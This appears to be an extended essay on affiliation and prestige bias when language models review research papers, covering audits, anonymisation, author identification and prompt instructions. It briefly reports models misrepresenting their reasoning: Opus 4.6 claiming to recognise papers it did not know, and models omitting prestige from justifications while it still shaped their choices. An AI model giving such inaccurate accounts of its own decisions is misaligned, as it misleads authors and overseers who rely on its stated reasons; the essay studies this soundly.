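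A single reviewer's reading does seem unreliable. When two of Uchida's reviewers judged the same submission without seeing names, their scores correlated at only 0.23. Under the model's assumptions, one such reading deserves roughly that much weight, so other evidence can count for a lot.

### What an audit of identical papers can show

Howell and colleagues accept that affiliation can indicate an author's resources and track record. But every version of a paper in their audit had the same content, so they argue that the affiliation added no information about the work and that any effect it had was bias.

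This is true for the experimenter, who assigned the affiliations and knows that the papers match. A reviewer sees one version and doesn't know that others exist. The text also leaves things out, such as whether the team ran the experiments as described, dropped the ones that failed or made mistakes in its code. If such problems were rarer at some institutions, a careful reviewer who can't see the data would score the two versions differently. The audit shows that GPT-4o-mini uses affiliation, but it can't show that this makes the model's judgements less accurate.

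Howell and colleagues also consider the defence that places are scarce, so an editor turns down a weaker-seeming paper because a better one will probably arrive from a famous laboratory. They reply that the language model judged each paper alone, with no queue and no limit on acceptances. That answers the argument about queues, but the weighting model produces a gap in quality scores even for a paper judged alone.

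Even so, the defence applies only to what a reviewer can't see, and much of a review concerns what is on the page. Vernon Smith's name raised human reviewers' ratings of the figures and tables in his paper, and hidden information about the research can hardly justify that increase.

The institutional averages also have to be accurate. The careers that GPT-4.1 nano invented reversed the real pattern of tenure, and a model with similar misconceptions about the quality of papers would apply the formula to the wrong numbers. Models do not seem to adjust the weight as the formula requires, since showing them more of each paper barely shrank the prestige gap in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

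### Whether seeing names helps reviewers choose

Testing whether affiliation is useful evidence requires some later measure of quality. Uchida compared reviews with and without names at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, and then followed up the 657 submissions. She found that affiliation predicted citations. Five years later, submissions by applicants at top-20 institutions averaged 32.7 citations, compared with 19.7 for those from lower-ranked universities.

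Yet the reviewers who saw names were no better at picking out the papers that would do well. In both groups, a submission that reviewers ranked 10 percentiles higher later ranked about 2.6 percentiles higher in citations. For publication in high-impact journals, the difference was 1.8 percentiles with names and 2.2 without. Uchida's estimates rule out that the conference lost more than about five citations per accepted paper by choosing papers without names.

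This is probably because the submissions already showed most of the difference. Reviewers scored the top-20 applicants 0.54 points higher out of ten without seeing names, and 0.79 points higher when they saw them. Once Uchida used the anonymous scores to account for a submission's content, real differences in quality explained almost none of the remaining gap between institutions. In a second experiment, she asked reviewers to predict citations, publication, how engaging the talk would be and who would benefit from it. Their answers didn't explain the gap either, so it looks more like a plain preference for top institutions.

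Students are also outsiders. Reviewers who saw names scored them 0.53 points lower than other applicants, mostly because of what they expected from the students' talks and partly because they misjudged the quality of the students' papers. Of the students' submissions, 58% led to a publication, compared with 53% of the others.

The result for institutions is less secure than the result for students. Showing names widened the institutional gap by 0.25 points, but the increase has a p-value of 0.18 after correction for testing several traits, so it may be due to chance. Citations also partly reflect an author's prestige, which should have made the scores given with names look more predictive, yet they had no advantage. Names didn't help even though the reviewers read only short summaries, the situation in which affiliation should help most according to the weighting model.

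The same test would work for LLM reviewers. Researchers could have a model score real submissions with and without their true affiliations, then check which set of scores better predicts later corrections, failed replications or citations. The papers would have to be new enough that the outcomes weren't in the training data.

### Objections that hold even if the averages are right

Even if the test came out the other way and affiliation did make scores more accurate, there would still be a case against using it. Howell and colleagues define bias in review as a breach of impartiality, which means applying the same criteria uniformly to every submission. An author's employer isn't among the criteria that conferences give their reviewers, so applying the same weighting formula to every paper wouldn't by itself meet that standard. Authors can also respond to criticism of an experiment by running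 another one, but they can't do anything about the average quality of their university's papers.

The philosophy paper *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* suggests a compromise in which editors keep the information about authors but spend more reviewing effort on unfamiliar authors. Extra readings raise w in the formula. If one reading deserves a weight of 0.5, four readings with independent errors deserve 0.8, and the gap falls from 0.5 points to 0.2.

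Although LLM reviews are cheap, this is difficult to do with a model because repeated reviews by similar models probably share many of their errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) analysed reviews from ICLR 2026 and generated new ones for 60 of the conference's papers. It found that AI reviewers lack the diversity of perspectives in human review. Four AI reviews may therefore provide little more information than one.

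Review also has several stages, and affiliation can count again at each. Suppose three reviewers with independent errors each give their own reading of a paper a weight of 0.8. Together their readings deserve a weight of about 0.92, so a one-point difference between institutions should now create a gap of only 0.08 points between scores. But if each reviewer has already adjusted for affiliation, averaging their scores leaves the gap at 0.2. Suppose the area chair then mistakes that average for an unadjusted one and applies the formula again. Affiliation has now been counted four times, and the gap rises to 0.26, more than three times what the evidence supports, even though each person followed a reasonable rule.

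Over a career, repeated advantages from prestige can build on each other. According to MIT News, the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the possibility that work by high-status researchers gets more attention than equivalent work by less well-known ones. In the flip-rate tests, prestige produced a net gain of at least 3 acceptances per 100 papers. An author whose chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 33% can expect 6.6 acceptances from 20 submissions instead of 6, a modest difference.

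But those acceptances go on the author's CV, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested responded more to a publication record than to an affiliation. The acceptances also raise the institution's apparent average. If reviewers estimate that average from past acceptances and citations, some of what they treat as evidence of quality results from earlier favouritism.

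The strength of the Matthew effect is hard to measure because good researchers also tend to gain status. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) looked at articles that scientists had published before they became Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigators, a prestigious appointment in the life sciences. The articles couldn't have changed, so any extra citations compared with a matched group should reflect the new status. The articles did gain citations, but the effect was small and short-lived.

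### Outsiders and novel ideas

The gain in citations was larger when an article's quality was more uncertain, and according to MIT News it was largest for papers in new areas of research and in lower-profile journals. The weighting model predicts this, since prestige should matter more when the work is harder to judge. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns researchers deciding what to cite, not reviewers deciding what to accept.

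Unconventional work can also do badly when reviewers do not know who wrote it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. The evaluators did not know who the applicants or the other evaluators were. A librarian assigned standard subject keywords to each proposal, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature.

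Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel proposals. In the regression, the most novel proposal scores an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. That estimate depends heavily on adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and proposal features such as the number of figures. Without any adjustments, the drop is 0.25 points and could easily be chance. The analysis also used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or about 50 proposals' worth. Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on average.

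They argue that their results don't fit a model in which novelty simply makes readings noisier. If it did, evaluators should have disagreed more about the novel proposals, and they didn't. But a reviewer who trusts a reading less also gives it less weight in the score. In the worked example, reading errors add 0.4 points of spread to the scores when w is 0.8, 0.5 points when w is 0.5, and 0.4 points when w is 0.2. The weighting model is therefore compatible with evaluators disagreeing no more about novel proposals than about others. A lower average score for novel proposals is harder to reconcile with the model, because noisier readings should pull the scores of anonymous proposals towards the overall average, not below it. To explain the lower average, evaluators would also have to believe that novel proposals are worse.

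Noise alone can still reduce the number of unconventional papers that get accepted. *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, by Heesen and Romeijn, studies biases between research programmes that come from the statistics of editorial decisions instead of from prejudice. In the weighting model, for example, two programmes can have papers that are equally good on average and equally varied. If a venue accepts every paper whose estimated quality is at least one standard deviation above the average, a programme with w at 0.8 gets 13% of its papers accepted. A programme that is harder to judge, with w at 0.5, gets only 8% accepted, because the estimates for its papers stay closer to the average. Its acceptance rate is more than a third lower, although no reviewer dislikes it and nobody has looked at an affiliation.

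Prestige may also keep some outsiders from submitting. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. Compared with similar fields, papers by the dead scientists' collaborators declined and papers by other researchers increased. In an earlier version of the study, that increase averaged 8.6%. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, drew on different literature and wrote papers that were unusually likely to become highly cited.

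The prospect of challenging the eminent scientists seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. The scientists had apparently not used their control of funding or journals to keep them out. In some fields, however, fewer outsiders entered when a scientist's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication. None of this evidence involves LLM reviewers, but it shows that the audits can miss a form of harm. They measure how a model treats existing papers, so they can't count the papers that outsiders never write because they expect a poor reception.

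### How LLM reviewers judge novelty

Language models don't appear to be hostile to new ideas, and they may be too generous in calling ideas new. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had eight models from 2024 and early 2025 review nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected. It sorted each strength and weakness by topic, such as validity, clarity or novelty, and compared the results with the points that had mattered in the human decisions.

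The models often praised novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, which human experts did much more often. They concentrated on technical validity instead. All eight models showed this pattern, whatever their size. The study compared only the topics of the comments, so it doesn't show whether the comments were correct. A newer benchmark for LLM-assisted review, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), also found that human reviewers criticised novelty more heavily than the models did.

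A model that praises most papers as novel could indirectly hurt unconventional authors, because a paper that really is novel gains little from the praise. Its score then depends more on technical checks, and a new approach may do worse on those because it has fewer established baselines and less earlier work to build on. Neither study tested this. Newer models may judge novelty better, since King and Worthington found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better reviews than paid experts, but they compared the quality of the reviews, not the treatment of unconventional papers.

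### An experiment that combines prestige and unconventionality

No published experiment on LLM review appears to vary an author's prestige and a paper's unconventionality together, or to test authors who say they have no affiliation. In the economics experiment, papers with a random name and no institution scored within about 0.1 points of anonymous ones, but those papers left out the affiliation rather than listing the author as an "independent researcher".

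A suitable design would start with recent submissions that the models can't have seen in training. Experts would pair papers that covered similar topics and had received similar scores in double-blind review, but one paper in each pair would be much less conventional. Each model would then score every paper under several author lines: a leading university, a lesser-known university in the same country, "independent researcher", a name alone, and no author. The same invented names would appear with every affiliation.

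For each paper, the experimenters would measure the gap in scores between the leading and the lesser-known university, then compare the average gap for unconventional papers with that for conventional ones. The weighting model predicts a larger gap for unconventional papers. If the model reviewer only adds a fixed bonus for prestige, the gaps should be equal. If it penalizes unconventional work regardless of who wrote it, those papers should score lower under every author line, but the gap should be the same as for conventional papers.

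Because the prediction depends on w, the experimenters would need to check that the unconventional papers are harder for the model to judge. They could compare the model's scores for anonymized papers with the average verdict of a large expert panel, separately for each kind of paper. Rerunning the same prompt wouldn't be enough, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose the gap is 0.2 points for conventional papers and 0.5 for unconventional ones, and varies between papers with a standard deviation of 1 point. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two gaps would require about 175 papers of each kind. If both gaps were half as large, which is closer to what most affiliation audits have found, it would require about 700 of each.

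A simpler version could present the same results in two ways, once as an extension of an accepted theory and once as a challenge to it. This would hold the methods and data fixed, but it would test only the model's response to unconventional claims, not to unconventional methods.

The independent researchers would provide a further check. Suppose their conventional papers score 0.3 points below those from the leading university, and w is 0.8 for conventional papers. The scores then imply an assumption that independent researchers' papers are 1.5 points worse on average, because 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1.5. If w is 0.5 for unconventional papers, the gap under the same assumption should be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 points. A much larger gap would suggest that the model combines the two cues into a stereotype, and treats an unconventional paper by someone without an institution as the work of a crank.

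## Hiding identities and telling the model to ignore them

A venue that doesn't want affiliation to count can remove the authors' identities from what the model reads, or leave them in and tell the model to ignore them. Removal is safer because the model never receives the affiliation, although some models can name a paper's authors from the title alone. Instructions have been less effective. In the most detailed test on research papers, a forceful instruction cut the number of choices that changed with prestige signals by less than a third, and a milder one may have increased it.

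### What has to go besides the author line

Acknowledgements name colleagues and funders, links to code often contain a username, and a phrase like "in our earlier work" points to a reference that names the authors. A PDF can also store its author's name in the file properties, where someone reading the pages wouldn't see it.

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences in 2016 to guess who had written the papers they were reviewing. At one, ASE, reviewers also explained their guesses. They mentioned the paper's topic 75 times, an obvious giveaway such as a reference to earlier work, a dataset or source code 31 times, a draft they had already read or reviewed 21 times, and a talk three times. At the other two conferences, reviewers said that citations had revealed the authors in 37% and 44%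 of the reviews that included a guess.

Researchers who test LLM reviewers now remove most of these clues. Alharbi deleted the author block, acknowledgements and reference list, and cropped out the page headers, which named the venue on accepted papers. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. Some of these models read page images instead of text, so the team painted the identifying regions white.

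A program can make the same deletions in every submission and then search the result for the authors' names, which the venue already has, to check that none remain. Howell and colleagues argue that a model is easier to blind than a person because it works only from the text it is given. A human reviewer may remember a talk about the work or look the paper up. In anonymous surveys at two double-blind conferences in 2021, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that more than a third of reviewers had searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

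### The cost of removing references

Deleting the reference list hides self-citations, but it also stops the reviewer from checking whether the paper credits earlier work or cites papers that don't exist. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had three models from 2026 rate ICLR submissions without references or appendices, then rate the full versions. The rating stayed the same in 67 of 68 cases.

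That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the scale ran from 1 to 4 and the models almost always gave a 2 or a 3. Two of the three, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had rated 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample a 2, so a modest change in their assessment would rarely have changed the rating. The test also covered only ratings, and the quality of the comments may have dropped more. In the *MMReview* benchmark, removing the references made models' scores for soundness and presentation less accurate.

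A venue could instead keep the reference list and mask only the entries for papers by the submission's authors. The model would see that the authors had cited themselves, but not who they were.

### How well models identify authors

GPT-4o-mini recognised six of the ten anonymised articles in Howell and colleagues' experiment. The journal had published them after the model's training data ended, but that data already included their titles and authors' names from preprints and press coverage. Rewording titles and abstracts, as the team did, is fine for an experiment but awkward for a venue that has to judge the paper as written.

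Newer models differ widely in how many papers they recognise. Guo gave them only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers whose decisions were already public. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named a first author for 27, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named every first author correctly. Neither recognised any of 20 invented titles, so they weren't simply answering yes to every title. Gemini 4 Argon recognised one of the 60 papers, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none.

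The models are much less likely to recognise new submissions. Of 30 ICLR 2027 papers still under review, Opus 5.5 recognised two and Fable 5.2 one. But of the 28 older papers that Opus 5.5 recognised, ten had been rejected or withdrawn from ICLR. Authors often send such papers to another venue, where removing their names would not hide their identities from Opus 5.5.

A model may also infer who wrote a paper it has never seen. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to identify authors from a paper's text and the names in its bibliography. The network attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in collections with up to 2,000 authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested general-purpose models on papers that dated from after the models' training. The models were given only a title, an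 abstract and five candidate authors, one of whom was the real author. Qwen2.5-72B picked the real author 42% of the time when the other four candidates worked on similar topics, and 69% of the time when they came from a broad pool of unrelated fields.

The 42% depends heavily on the models having a list of candidates. When Gloire and Mitra let the models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. A model reviewing a paper normally has no such list, so the 42% probably overstates how well these two models, both from 2024, would identify authors on their own. It better reflects what happens when a reviewer already suspects a few people and asks a chatbot to choose among them.

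Gloire and Mitra also report that their model was nearly four times as accurate as the 20 graduate researchers in their study, who got 11% right. Random guessing would get 20% right, so the model was about twice as accurate as chance. The graduate researchers put the real author in their top three only 41% of the time, while a random order would do so 60% of the time. People have no obvious reason to do worse than chance, so something may be wrong with the task or its scoring.

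Le Goues and colleagues provide a better human benchmark, because their reviewers were judging real submissions.

| Who guessed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, 2016 (Le Goues and colleagues) | Name an author of the paper under review, if they thought they knew | Correct in 10% to 26% of reviews |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Gloire and Mitra) | Choose from five candidates, given title and abstract | 42% correct (chance: 20%) |
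| Claude Opus 5.5 (Guo) | Name the first author of an already decided paper from its title | 27 of 60 correct |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Guo) | The same | 0 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Guo) | Recognise the title of a paper still under review | 2 of 30 |

The human reviewers usually didn't guess, but when they did, they were right 72% to 85% of the time. Because each paper had several reviewers, at least one of them identified an author for 25% to 50% of papers. So even Opus 5.5 seems less likely than a human reviewer to know who wrote a new submission. The comparison is rough because Guo's test used only 30 new submissions and showed the model only their titles.

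### Naming an author and using the name

A model that can name a paper's author when asked may still give the paper the same score. Guo compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 on 39 ICLR 2026 papers. Opus 4.6 said it recognised the paper in 11 reviews and rated all 11 on the accept side, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that the authors had withdrawn. Based on its ratings of comparable papers, about five acceptances would be expected. Opus 5.5 said it recognised 14 papers and rated five on the accept side, the same number as expected.

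Opus 4.6 probably wasn't familiar with the papers it seemed to favour for being familiar. When Guo asked it about the 39 papers separately, it recognised none. In other reviews it claimed to recognise 19 ICLR 2027 submissions, all of which first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release. The answer format put the rating before the question about recognition, so Opus 4.6 may have tended to call a paper familiar after rating it highly.

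Something similar may happen with human reviewers. At PLDI, one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, the acceptance rate was 6.8% for papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22.3% for papers with a correct guess, and 25.0% for papers with only wrong guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associated good papers with known researchers, so they were more willing to guess when they liked a paper. Possibly, reviewers were also kinder to papers they believed were by someone well known.

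Opus 5.5 is the better test case because it does remember papers. Guo lists 18 papers that Opus 5.5 recognised and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 5.5 accepted three of them and Opus 4.6 accepted eight. Opus 5.5 is a harsher reviewer in general, so these results can't rule out a small bias towards papers it recognises, but they show no sign of a large one. Konan and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of their test papers but predicted the conference's decisions no better for those than for the rest.

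None of these comparisons accounted for who the authors were. If recognition helped famous authors and hurt obscure ones, the two effects could cancel out. To test this, researchers could take papers whose authors a model can name and have it review each paper twice, once as written and once with the title and abstract reworded until it can no longer name the authors. If recognition affects the reviews this way, the rewording should lower scores more for famous authors than for obscure ones.

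### Models with web search

A search tool can undo this anonymisation in one query. Guo looked for preprints of 3,997 ICLR 2027 submissions and found that 29% had one with a matching title, which named the authors. Venues differ on whether authors can post preprints during review. Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that NeurIPS and ICML allowed this, but INFOCOMM, a networking conference, did not.

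Preprints reveal prestigious authors to human reviewers slightly more often than other authors. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had already seen specific preprints outside the review process. They had in about 11% of cases when an author worked at a top-10 institution, and in 7% otherwise. A model that searches by title doesn't need to come across a paper by chance, so which authors it can identify would depend mainly on who posts preprints.

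Switching search off, as Guo did, solves the problem but makes it harder for the model to judge whether an idea is new. The AAAI-26 system kept search, but its instruction to cite only published work restricts what appears in the review, so a search could still return the authors' own preprint. It would be more reliable to filter out results that match the submission's title or list its authors before they reach the model.

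### Telling the model to ignore prestige

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, the September 2026 audit in which models chose one of ten papers, compared three versions of the prompt. The table shows how often swapping prestige signals between papers changed the recommendation and how often the models' justifications mentioned authority.

| Prompt | What it told the model | Recommendations changed | Justifications mentioning authority |
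|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Choose the paper that best addresses the question | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | Judge technical contribution, methods and relevance, and disregard fame, institution, h-index and citations | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | Ignore all prestige signals, including venues, and judge only the abstract | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong prompt helped all eight models. The mild prompt made little difference on average (p = 0.059), and in the recommendation audit it appears to have backfired in the three leading closed models. The share of changed recommendations rose from 21.2% to 26.0% in GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell in four of the five small open models.

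The evidence that the mild prompt backfired is weaker than the evidence that the strong prompt helped. None of the three increases is statistically significant alone, though together they are (p = 0.02). The audit also has no measure of random variation, so the mild prompt may have made the models less consistent rather than more deferential.

The difference between the two prompts is also hard to interpret. The strong prompt was more emphatic, but only it told models to ignore publication venues, the most influential signal in the team's pilot. A mild prompt that mentioned venues might have worked just as well.

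Neither instruction did much to reduce the effect of inflated credentials. When middling papers received impressive metadata, 21.8% of recommendations changed under the neutral prompt and 21.0% under the strong one.

The strong prompt reduced mentions of authority much more than it reduced authority's apparent influence. Compared with the neutral prompt, mentions fell by 76%, while changed recommendations fell by 29%, from 44.2% to 31.4%. Some of that gap is an artefact, because some recommendations would change at random even if a model ignored prestige. If random changes made up 20 percentage points of each rate, the remaining changes would have fallen from 24.2% to 11.4%, or by 53%, which is still less than the drop in mentions. The strong prompt also asked models to justify their choice using only the research content, so a model could comply by leaving prestige out of its explanation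 even if prestige still affected its decision.

The audit didn't test deleting the metadata, which would have left nothing to swap. A literature search tool could hide the metadata from the model and still show it to users. The model would choose papers using only their titles and abstracts, and the tool would add the venues and citation counts afterwards.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling an LLM reviewer to ignore affiliation narrows the gap in its scores. Howell and colleagues expect removing the affiliation to be more reliable, though they didn't compare the two, because fairness instructions have brought only superficial or unstable improvements in other high-stakes decisions. QwQ's reviews also give reason to doubt that the instruction would work, since the model sometimes marked down a paper from a less prestigious university even after writing that affiliation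 shouldn't matter.

Reviewing models can also fail to follow much simpler instructions. Guo told two versions of Claude Opus that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers and that only about the top 30% should get a rating of 3 or 4. Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%. A venue that relied on an instruction to prevent prestige bias would need to retest the instruction whenever the model changed.

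### What conferences have done

AAAI-26 was double-blind, so authors' names should not have reached the model. However, Biswas and colleagues gave their system the submitted PDF and a text version made from it, so any name left in the paper would have reached it. An automated check then looked for problems in the finished reviews, and a person inspected the ones it flagged for faults that included revealing the authors' identities. That could catch a review that named an author, but not one that treated a paper more leniently because of who wrote it.

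ICML 2026 instead regulated the reviewers, through the two policies on LLM use that Kim and colleagues studied. ICML is also double-blind, so the submissions that reviewers might give a chatbot have no author line. The chatbot may still search for the title, depending on the product and its settings.

At a single-blind journal, the reviewer's copy includes the authors' names, and restricting which tasks an LLM may help with doesn't remove them. The journal could supply a second, anonymised copy for use with LLMs, or a reviewing tool that removes the names before passing the paper to the model.
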